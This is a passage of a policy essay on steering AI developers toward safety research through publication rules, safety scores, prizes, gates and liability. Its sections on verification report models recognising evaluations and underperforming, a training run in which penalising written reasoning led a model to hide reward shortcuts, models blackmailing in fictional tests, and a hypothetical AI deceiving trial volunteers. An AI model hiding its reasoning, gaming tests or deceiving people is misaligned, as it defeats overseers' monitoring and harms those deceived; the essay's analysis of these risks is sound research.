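The policy is much weaker on publication. A scientist's safety plan may include telling a journal about the risks before submitting a paper, and journals "could consider" a stricter review than usual. Nearly all of the policy's controls apply before the experiment, when reviewers have to predict the results. They must judge whether experts would see more than a trivial likelihood of a dangerous outcome, and weigh this against benefits such as new treatments. An equivalent check on AI research at the funding stage would again raise the problem of classifying mixed research from a description.

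The policy also shows how much a condition on grants can miss. The ban covers only federally funded research, so stopping all such work would take new legislation, according to the policy's first footnote. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must report their other gain-of-function projects every year. Institutions that take none are only encouraged to follow similar procedures, although refusing could count against them if they later seek federal money. The ban also leaves out most purely computational work, including software that designs new organisms.

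This gap would be far wider in AI, where private companies train the leading models with their own money. A rule attached to safety grants would bind a university group that builds an inspection tool, but not a developer that runs project C. A government could also reach some developers by attaching the rule to its AI contracts, much as the pathogen policy uses the prospect of future funding to influence institutions that currently get none.

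### How researchers respond to restrictions

The United States tried compulsory secrecy on a large scale during the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied about 11,200 secrecy orders that the patent office issued, covering roughly one in every 25 patent applications. An inventor who received one couldn't get a patent until officials lifted the order, and risked up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention.

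Four agencies advised the patent office on these orders. Any one of them could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it, and officials tended to be cautious. One agency recorded only 311 early releases among 4,837 orders. A review board for AI would have a similar incentive to be cautious, because people would blame it for a harmful paper but would seldom hear about a useful one it had stopped.

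The secrecy seems to have worked, since new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or publications until the war ended. But later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for a long time, and Gross attributes this to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Companies that received many orders also moved their patenting into other fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. Large companies were less affected.

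A secrecy rule probably wouldn't cause the same shift among AI developers, though someone who wants less capability research might welcome it. The companies made that shift because secrecy took away their chance to profit from a patent, whereas AI developers already profit from ideas they choose to keep secret, so the rule would do them little harm. It would harm academics more, because they need publications to get jobs and further grants, so it could drive away the outside researchers whom a safety funder most wants to attract.

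Scientists can also look for funding that doesn't carry the condition. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by counting later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited the field's founding discoveries. They compared these counts with citations to early work on RNA interference, a breakthrough from the same period that the policy didn't cover.

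American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities led the recovery, apparently by finding other sources of money. Research by Americans who worked with partners abroad also declined less than other American research.

Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a funding rule most often when their field is exciting, other money is available, and they disagree with the reason for the rule. The first two conditions clearly hold for AI capability research, and the third holds for many capability researchers. A restriction on grants might therefore delay some work for a few years and then leave more of the research to the institutions with the most private money.

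### Publishing everything the safety quota produces

The AI Futures Project would instead require publication, as a way to enforce its proposed minimum share of compute for safety research. The share would start low, perhaps at 5 per cent, so that little harm would follow even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability. Companies would have to publish the results and code of every project that used this compute, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture.

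Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more of their work. The auditors would have full records of the work and instructions to make sure that any capability progress was still published. This review would be almost the reverse of the one that a restricted grant would require. The government would adjust the rules until they seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the share, perhaps to 25 per cent.

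To see how this changes the developer's choice, suppose that rivals copy the work it publishes, and it loses a share *L* of its earnings from capability as a result.

| | *L* = 0 | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 0.75 | *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain from A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Developer's gain from B | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Developer's gain from C | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Payment per unit of safety needed to favour A | above 1 | above 0.5 | above 0.25 | above 0 |

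Publication works like a corrective tax on capability because it reduces the developer's gain from C by four times as much as its gain from A. At *L* = 0.5, the developer's gains are the same as under a tax of 0.5 per unit of capability. Unlike a tax, publication doesn't require anyone to measure capability, since rivals will copy whatever is worth copying. But the rivals then use what they copy, while a tax only moves money to the government.

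The developer still prefers C to A for any *L* below 1, and at 1 it has no preference. Somebody therefore has to pay for safety as well. With a payment of *p* for each unit of safety, A earns the developer 1 − *L* + 3*p* and C earns it 4 × (1 − *L*). The developer prefers A to C once *p* exceeds 1 − *L*, and the same payment makes A better than B. If the developer loses three-quarters of its capability gain by publishing, a prize needs to be only a quarter as large as it would if the developer kept the whole gain.

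Openness alone gives developers much less reason to relabel capability research, but no reason to do safety research. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and must publish the research it does with 25 of them. At *L* = 0.75, it earns about 6 if it fills the quota with A and 25 if it fills it with C. Outsiders could at least see that it had chosen C. But to act on their complaints, officials would have to decide that the work wasn't safety research, and the publication requirement was meant to spare them that decision.

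The AI Futures Project would also let companies meet the quota by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. Donating may be the better option, since the nonprofits don't sell models.

The group considers a private version of the quota competitive with the published one. Auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from the work's capability insights, and the government would adjust the quota accordingly. Auditors would have to classify the research, which the published version avoids, but they would also produce an estimate of the spillover into capability. Judging by Gan's model, that estimate would be especially useful.

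### Opening all AI research

A more radical plan would extend the rule to nearly all research on the most advanced AI, as part of an agreement between the United States and China. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, calls this "total research transparency". Code, algorithms and experimental results would be public. The models would stay inside secure data centres, along with much of the training data. Anyone could buy compute there and run experiments on a model still in training.

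Supporters of required publication think it would change companies' research priorities. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which helps people monitor them. A model that reasoned in long strings of numbers might be more capable but harder to check. Each company has a reason to explore such designs because a competitor might develop one first. If companies could see each other's work, they could stop worrying about being surprised, and they would gain little from developing such a design because competitors could copy it at once.

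Openness would also give outside researchers much better evidence. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, an outside evaluator, describes trying to assess the risks at several AI companies without such openness. METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to those risks. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies decided what to redact.

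For several months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the information. Once METR could talk to more people, the new people raised many considerations the group had missed. This is one person's account, and it is more about assessing risk than inventing safety techniques, but it is good evidence that secrecy makes it harder to find out what is dangerous.

### The costs of openness

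The same METR employee accepts that total transparency would destroy most of the value of the companies' intellectual property and give up a large part of the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that Chinese companies would need roughly a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of their progress comes from American models and algorithms. If only the United States published all its research, it would lose some of the time it might otherwise use to slow down.

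Publication is also irreversible. A government can change a compute quota it regrets, but it can't withdraw a published algorithm. If researchers published a method efficient enough to train a dangerous model on modest hardware, controls on large data centres would no longer be enough. This is a strong reason for caution about openness, even if such a discovery seems unlikely.

A narrower rule that covers only safety research requires companies to disclose less, but it can make the research worse. A company won't want to use its newest code in an experiment if it has to publish that code. Its safety team may test an inspection tool on an older system instead, and the tool may then fail on the model that customers use. Exceptions for sensitive code reduce this problem, but a company can also use them to hide capability insights.

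Companies that have to publish every result might also avoid research that could embarrass them. *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the example of tests for misbehaviour. A company may prefer not to run these tests, or may choose research that looks good. The Hugging Face case has already given company lawyers a reason to worry about publishing evidence of danger, and a duty to publish everything would add to that worry unless the tests were compulsory too.

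In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take a position between restricting publication and requiring it. They want AI companies to go back to sharing more of the general science of AI, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described GPT-3's design and training. They think most leading American and Chinese companies already understand the industry-wide measurements, so publishing these would do little to change who is ahead.

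But they would leave this sharing voluntary, and they accept that recent breakthroughs unknown abroad may be less suitable for publication. The only information they would legally require companies to publish is about risk, such as how a company manages the dangers of automated AI research. This requirement would help outsiders judge a company's precautions, but it would hardly affect the company's choice between A and C, because the company could keep the valuable part of C secret.

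### Whether capability does more harm when it spreads

The camps disagree about whether a capability insight does more harm when many companies have it or when one company keeps it. In the example, a unit of capability does 0.5 units of harm when one developer uses it and 1 when a rival of the same size uses it too. On those figures alone, restriction is better. But a secret lead can also do harm by making rivals rush to catch up or by giving one company too much power. If this additional harm exceeds 0.5 per unit of capability, and publication would remove it, openness is better.

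Supporters of restriction tend to worry about who else will get the insight, because each additional user adds another chance of an accident or an attack, and the least careful user may matter most. Supporters of openness worry more about the leading company. They expect companies to race less when a discovery no longer gives them an advantage. In Gan's model of such a race, full openness has a similar effect.

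*AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that badly designed regulation is a greater danger than secret AI projects, because governments that can't consult independent experts will have to rely on the companies they are regulating.

The answer also depends on how well secrecy would work. *AI 2040 transparency plan* offers rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders:

| Policy | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
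|---|---|
| Publish almost everything | about 67% |
| Keep research inside a secure site, but let researchers go home and auditors publish edited reports | about 47% |
| Keep researchers and auditors on site and allow no communication out | about 14% |

The estimates come from people who say they aren't security experts. If the estimates are roughly right, moderate secrecy protects only another 20 per cent of progress compared with publishing almost everything. Most of the protection comes from isolating the researchers, which few of them would accept and which would cut them off from outside criticism.

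The AI Futures Project's advice on publication depends on what China does. Under an agreement that opened research in both the United States and China, the project would require nearly everything to be published. If the United States acts alone, the project would require publication only of safety research, although it would reconsider if Chinese companies were going to steal the secrets anyway.

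## Whether anyone can verify that a system is safe

Compute taxes and publication rules can make capability research less profitable, but they give developers no reason to do safety research. Prizes, deployment gates and credits for certified systems do give them a reason, but all three depend on a safety score, the measurement used in place of true safety when deciding whether to pay or give permission. The three-project example rests mostly on the assumption that this score is accurate. In practice, the score may rise just because a system has become more capable. A system may also learn to do well on the test, or its developer may learn how to make it do well, without the system becoming any safer.

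### Paying for one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how to pay people whose job has several parts. It begins with a dispute about paying schoolteachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the exam didn't cover. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to the test.

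In a simple version of the model, an employer can measure only one of a worker's two tasks. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best payment for each unit of that task is:

- payment = value of the measured task − *s* × value of the unmeasured task

Here *s* is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose a unit of exam drill is worth 10 to a school and a unit of creative teaching is worth 8. If each extra unit of drill displaces half a unit of creative teaching, the school should pay 6 per unit of drill. If it displaces 1.25 units, the school should pay nothing. If drill makes creative teaching easier, *s* is negative and the school should pay more than 10.

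A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't measure care and attention to detail. If a careless job is worthless and the builder will do some careful work without a bonus, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality.

That assumption is doubtful for AI developers. In the example, safety earns the developer nothing, so with a flat payment it would still run project C, the larger training run. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other advice is more useful. An employer who can't measure a task can make competing tasks less attractive, for instance by restricting outside work, and give the hard-to-measure tasks to separate people on fixed pay. A government could similarly tax capability, offer prizes for the kinds of safety it can measure, and fund outside groups with ordinary grants to study the rest.

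### When the score rises with capability

Suppose a project's score equals its safety plus *k* times its capability, so the score is accurate when *k* = 0. The table shows each project's score and what it would cost a funder to get the developer to choose A, the inspection tool.

| *k* | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Payment per point needed to favour A | Least the funder pays for A |
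|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | above 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | above 2 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | above 5 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | no payment works | – |

A developer that moves from project C to project A loses 3 in sales. An accurate score (*k* = 0) rises by 3 with that move, so the payment per point must exceed 1 to make the move worthwhile. At *k* = 0.5 the score rises by only 1.5, so the payment per point must exceed 2. In general, it must exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). At *k* = 1 every project scores 4, so no payment per point can influence which project the developer chooses.

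Taxing the competing task helps, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict. At *k* = 0.5, a tax of 0.5 per unit of capability lowers the necessary payment from 2 back to 1.

A prize based on a bad score can also be worse than no prize. Suppose compute costs 5 a unit, so that none of the three projects is worth running without the prize. If *k* is 0.5 and the funder pays 1 per point, the developer earns 4.5 from A, 5.5 from B and 6 from C. It will run B and C but not A, so the safety prize will have paid for larger training runs.

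Gates fail at a much lower *k* than prizes do. Take a developer with 100 units of compute that must score 90 before it can sell anything. At *k* = 0.5, it can put everything into C, score 200 and pass without doing any safety research. It could pass this way at any *k* of 0.225 or more. Officials could raise the requirement to 245, which would again make the developer put 30 units into A. But to choose that number, they would have to know both *k* and the developer's compute. If its compute grew to 123 units, the developer could pass with C alone.

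### Which safety tests track capability

Ren and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to identify which safety tests have this problem. They studied 27 base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 26 chat models. They combined 12 ordinary capability tests into a single score, choosing the combination that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. They then compared how the models ranked on this score and on each of about 20 safety tests.

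A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings match exactly, and a correlation of zero means that they are unrelated. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Safety test | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts | 88.8% |
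| ETHICS | Recognise what is right in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoid stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Calibration error | Be only as confident as its accuracy warrants | 20.1% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refuse harmful requests despite tricks | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
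| WMDP, biology | Lack knowledge useful for making weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to general capability. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics correlated with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves did not, but the researchers warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. The correlation can depend as much on the scoring formula as on the subject of the test. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with capability because it also rewards a model for getting more answers right.

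A negative correlation can be appropriate. A more capable model usually knows more about weapons, which makes it more dangerous, so scores on a good test of danger should get worse as capability rises. If *k* were −0.5 in the example, the three projects would score 2.5, −0.5 and −2, which equal their effects on other people. Any payment above two-thirds per point would then favour A. This is the same fraction of the harm that a developer has to pay for under liability.

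A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random numbers would also be unrelated to capability. These correlations measure how closely two rankings match, not *k*, which is the number of points a developer gains by making its system more capable and doing nothing else. Capable models often come from rich companies that also spend more on safety, which could raise the correlation even for a test with a *k* of zero. The results give reason to doubt particular tests, but an official couldn't use them to set a prize.

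### Whether the tests agree with one another

If several tests of the same property ranked models in the same order, officials could have some confidence that the tests were measuring something real. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such agreement across 53 models and 56 tests, 39 of them for safety. Capability tests mostly agreed. Safety tests meant to measure the same property often didn't, and some pairs of tests for refusal or bias had correlations near or below zero. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024, so it isn't limited to older models.

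Some of the disagreement between tests may be reasonable, because a word like "bias" covers several different problems. But if a rule requires a good fairness score without naming the test, a developer can report whichever test its model does best on.

BBQ, the most familiar bias test, shows how this can go wrong. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies report when they release a commercial model.

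*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reexamined nine safety tests from Ren and colleagues' data that were unrelated to capability. Many had very low correlations with one another, although the three jailbreak tests clearly agreed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a score with a low *k*, but it doesn't establish that the test predicts harm outside the laboratory.

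*k* can also depend on how a test is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four tests for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a higher main score than five of the 21 models.

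AgentHarm, another of the four, tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored best of the 18 tested, which may be partly because it was less able to complete the tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety across 21 models. When they added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16. That change is within the margin of error, but an official who had set *k* using the first group could easily have been wrong about the second.

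Most tests also measure something only loosely related to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81 per cent looked only for risks that people had already defined, 79 per cent relied on pass or fail rates, and only 36 tests distinguished between degrees of harm.

Yu and colleagues consider current tests an inadequate basis for claiming that a system is safe to deploy, which is the claim a gate would require. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 98 per cent of requests involving self-harm and 95 per cent of hateful ones. Although these rates are similar, about six times as many hateful requests get through, partly because they are almost three times as common.

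### Systems and developers that perform for the test

A precise unit of measurement doesn't prevent cheating. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during those tests. The testers measured the exhaust correctly, but the cars polluted far more on the road.

An AI system could do something similar without anyone at the company intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in some tests when the company suppressed signs of this recognition inside the model. Models have improved a great deal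 since, and companies now treat the problem as routine. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Google's report also contains a striking case of a measurement that improved while behaviour got worse. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of trouble. (A shortcut here means a way of earning the training reward without properly doing the task.) Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

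- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. An inspector who scored the model on its reasoning would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty likely taught the model to stop mentioning them. Google did not use the penalised run in any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

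The company did this by accident and reported it. A developer with a prize or a licence at stake would have a financial reason to make the model's reasoning look harmless, and could do so while believing it was training the model to behave well.

Written reasoning may become less informative even without such pressure. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety score that relies on reading a model's reasoning could therefore become less accurate with each new model.

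### What anyone can check today

People who argue about whether safety is verifiable often have different properties in mind. The table sorts four of them from easiest to hardest to check.

| Property | Best check available | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A program meets its specification | A computer checks a mathematical proof | Dangers that the specification leaves out |
| A system resists misuse | Skilled people and programs attack it | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |
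| A system has no hidden goals | Behavioural tests, and tools that read its internal activity | A system that behaves well only when tested |
| Future systems will be safe | Extrapolation from current systems | Anything that changes with the next model |

Proofs about code are the most reliable form of verification because nobody has to trust the person who wrote them. They used to be too laborious for most software, but Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making them feasible at a much larger scale. A funder could reasonably offer a prize for a proof that the software around a model never passes on a command without permission. But a proof that the model will not harm anyone is not yet possible, because nobody can write a specification for that.

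Resistance to misuse is harder to establish, but a successful attack is clear evidence against it. Different tests of it also tend to agree. Besides the three jailbreak tests, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for general knowledge. (Desai and colleagues found much less agreement among refusal tests, so officials would still have to choose carefully.)

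How well attacks test a system's safeguards depends on the attackers' skill. Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find as many ways past its safeguards as the hundreds of people who had tried for cash rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how it compared the two on its filters for biological weapons between April and September 2026, and marks the goal as complete. This is progress, and it suggests that an assessor could run a demanding test cheaply and often. But the company set the goal because it expects to face more sophisticated attackers, including governments.

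Hidden goals are a different kind of problem, because an inspector has to show that they are absent. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests in a row. By the usual statistical rule, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 330 uses. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses would take 3 million tests without a failure. Both figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't tell the two apart, and a model with a hidden goal would have the most reason to try to distinguish them.

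No one can test future systems yet. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something distinct from general ability, but newer models' scores on them mostly reflect that ability. A technique that works on today's models might similarly stop working on later ones, or become unnecessary.

### Secret tests, juries, delayed payment and a look inside

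Keeping the test secret is the simplest remedy. Yu and colleagues found that 89 per cent of safety tests use fixed data, so a developer can train on the questions, deliberately or not. The AI Futures Project recommends including private tests when the government measures capability. Secrecy would prevent developers from training on the questions, but it does nothing about *k*, since a more capable model also does better on questions it hasn't seen. It also doesn't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested.

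To bring out any ability a model hides by deliberately underperforming, the group suggests training it briefly on the relevant task. The group also suggests having automated auditors search the company's research records for signs that someone trained the model to do badly. These methods seem promising for finding hidden abilities, but it is less clear how they would reveal a hidden intention.

A jury of experts can ask questions that a fixed test can't address, such as whether a larger model would have scored just as well without the new technique. The jury is then estimating *k* case by case. Delaney worries that entrants would learn what the judges like to hear and optimise for that. Experts' time is also scarce, and Delaney suggests that advanced AI might later do some of the judging. But an AI jury might mostly reward the kind of answer that AI judges favour. Among tests of reasoning,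 comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that the use of a language model as the grader predicted agreement between two tests better than the property the tests were meant to measure.

Delaying payment gives the judges more evidence, since they can see whether a technique still works on later models and whether other developers adopted it. This is probably the best available remedy for research whose value depends on future systems. It doesn't help with an irreversible disaster, because there may be no one alive to withhold payment. For this reason, the AI Futures Project argues for judging risk in advance, when the judges have much weaker evidence.

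The most ambitious remedy is to look inside the model. If an inspector could read its goals, it would matter much less whether the model recognised the test. Lindsey's account is the best recent evidence of how close this is, and it is mixed. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full explanation of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because that goal has proved so difficult. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

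Lindsey is more hopeful about tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses them in monitors for its working systems, and has used interpretability to investigate why models misbehaved, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An assessor could therefore use them to look for problems, and perhaps refuse a licence on finding one. Finding none would be too weak as evidence to justify a prize for a model with no hidden goals.

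Attaching money to these tools could also make them less reliable. Prasad and colleagues have already turned probes of a model's internal activity into a training reward, and Google's accident shows what can happen when training affects what inspectors examine. An assessor should probably keep some of its tools private and forbid developers to train against the rest. That ban would be hard to enforce without access to the company's training records.

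### A trial that would settle the dispute

Researchers could measure *k* much more directly than they have so far. They would start with identical copies of one model, train some further with extra compute and no safety work, and record how much the safety score rose for each unit of capability gained. They would then give the same amount of compute to several safety projects and measure the effects on safety and capability again. The companies that train the largest models could do this most easily, but an outside group would have to choose the tests.

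Officials could correct for a high *k* if they knew its value. At *k* = 1, the three projects all score 4, but subtracting their capability of 1, 3 and 4 leaves their true safety of 3, 1 and 0. This correction is realistic because capability tests agree with one another fairly well. It would give developers a reason to hide capability, so brief training to bring out hidden abilities would be useful.

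The trial would also have to show that the score detects danger. One team would give some of the models hidden goals, leave others clean, and train some of the flawed ones to evade inspection. A separate team would then try to identify the flawed models without knowing how many there were. Suppose that, outside the trial, one in ten models that developers submit has a hidden goal. If the inspection catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly fails 5 per cent of clean models, a model that passes has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being flawed. If it catches only half, the chance rises to 5.5 per cent, and a licence would provide rather little assurance of safety.

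Researchers would need to repeat the trial on the next generation of models without redesigning the inspection. If the inspection still worked and *k* stayed roughly the same, sceptics would have little reason to oppose prizes and gates for the dangers it covered. If it failed, supporters should stop proposing to pay for the absence of hidden goals and limit these instruments to code and resistance to misuse. Even a success would apply only to the kinds of flaw that somebody had thought to plant.

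## Whether developers can be made to pay for the worst harms

Liability doesn't require anyone to score a system's safety in advance, because a court can assess the harm after it happens. But it does require a developer that can pay the damages and a court that still exists to award them, and neither is likely after the disasters that most worry safety researchers.

### A company can lose only what it has

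*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and companies that can't pay all the damages they might owe. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident for which they would owe $100,000 the same as one for which they would owe $30,000, because they lose everything either way.

Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion, and its next model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. The company can lose at most $500 billion, so it expects to pay $5 billion in damages, or 5 per cent of the expected harm. In the three-project example, the developer switches from the larger training run in C to the inspection tool in A only if it pays for more than two-thirds of the harm. At 5 per cent, it gains 3.9 from C and about 1.1 from A, so liability has almost no effect on its choice.

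The company will also release models it shouldn't. If it expects this one to earn $20 billion, it comes out $15 billion ahead after allowing for damages, while society ends up $80 billion worse off.

Liability gives developers the least incentive to do research that limits the size of a disaster. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. Halving that chance would save society $50 billion in expectation and the company $2.5 billion. Limiting the harm to $1 trillion would save society $90 billion in expectation and the company nothing, because it would go bankrupt in either case.

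Shavell finds that negligence law handles this problem somewhat better than strict liability. Suppose proper care costs $4 billion and halves the risk. Under strict liability, that care saves the company only $2.5 billion, so the company won't take it. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so the same care saves it the full $5 billion. But a court can apply this rule only if it knows what proper care is, and nobody yet knows that for the most advanced models.

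Whether developers could pay depends on the size of the accident. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, considered a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive it, while many start-ups probably couldn't. Trout concludes that inability to pay distorts the industry less than the race for customers and the overconfidence of founders do. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but a $10 trillion one would bankrupt all of these companies. A government that considers a developer vital to the economy could also rescue it, so the developer might not lose everything it has.

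The law could require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A chemical plant might do millions of dollars of damage in a rare accident but only $100,000 on average, and its owner might be willing to pay the average. For AI, a minimum of $10 trillion would be a ban. Courts could also hold parent companies and shareholders liable, which helps if they have more money than the developer and some control over it. Criminal penalties for executives don't depend on the company's assets, but they are costly to impose.

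### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil proposes making developers pay for the large risk early, in cases where they still can. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and perhaps a few hundred fall ill and sue. The court would compensate them for their injuries, then add punitive damages for the much worse harms the company risked by deploying such a system.

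A jury would set the amount by estimating the risk as the company should have seen it at the time of deployment. In Weil's example, the company ran a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a million people and a 1 in a million risk of human extinction. At $10 million a life, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second to about $80 billion, without counting future generations.

The court would also have to allow for the chance that no payable accident happens before the disaster. The $500 billion company leaves $95 billion of expected harm unpaid. If it has a 50 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident first, punitive damages of $190 billion would make up for the unpaid harm. If the chance is 10 per cent, the damages would have to be $950 billion, which is more than the company has. In this simplified version, punitive damages can fully make up for the unpaid harm only if the chance of a payable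 accident is at least 19 per cent.

Weil points out that the policy can succeed without an accident or a jury award ever happening, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents will try to prevent them. Juries also don't have to be precise, as long as they don't consistently guess too high or too low. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting their discretion with a fixed formula that would raise the award for each of several danger signs present. Weil finds the formula fairly arbitrary and doubts that it would remove as much discretion as it seems to.

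However, somebody has to be willing to sue. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was close to the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face asked OpenAI for records and computing power instead of going to court. American courts also normally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far these can exceed compensation. If the patients in the drug trial won $100 million in compensation, punitive damages of $190 billion would be 1,900 times as large. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to make such a change themselves and that legislation is more realistic.

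### Preventing only the small accidents

A developer might respond by preventing the smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of disaster. Suppose the $500 billion company can buy a filter for $1 billion that prevents 90 per cent of the smaller accidents but does nothing about the disaster. It can also spend $10 billion on research that halves both risks. With a punitive award of $190 billion and a 50 per cent chance of a smaller accident, the filter saves the company $85.5 billion in expected awards. Once it has the filter, the research would save it only another $7.25 billion, which is less than its cost. The company therefore skips the research, even though the reduced risk of disaster would have been worth $50 billion to society.

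Weil told AXRP that this possibility worries him. He proposes that punitive damages depend on how much a serious effort to prevent this kind of accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. They should be small if a cheap filter would have prevented the accident without reducing that risk, and large if the only good way to prevent it was to make the system itself safer.

This is a good reply to half of the objection. The company no longer saves a huge amount by buying the filter, but it still has little reason to do the research, because an accident that a cheap, superficial fix could prevent now carries almost no punitive damages. It would do the research only if it also risked another kind of accident, one whose damages it could pay and that was hard to prevent without the research.

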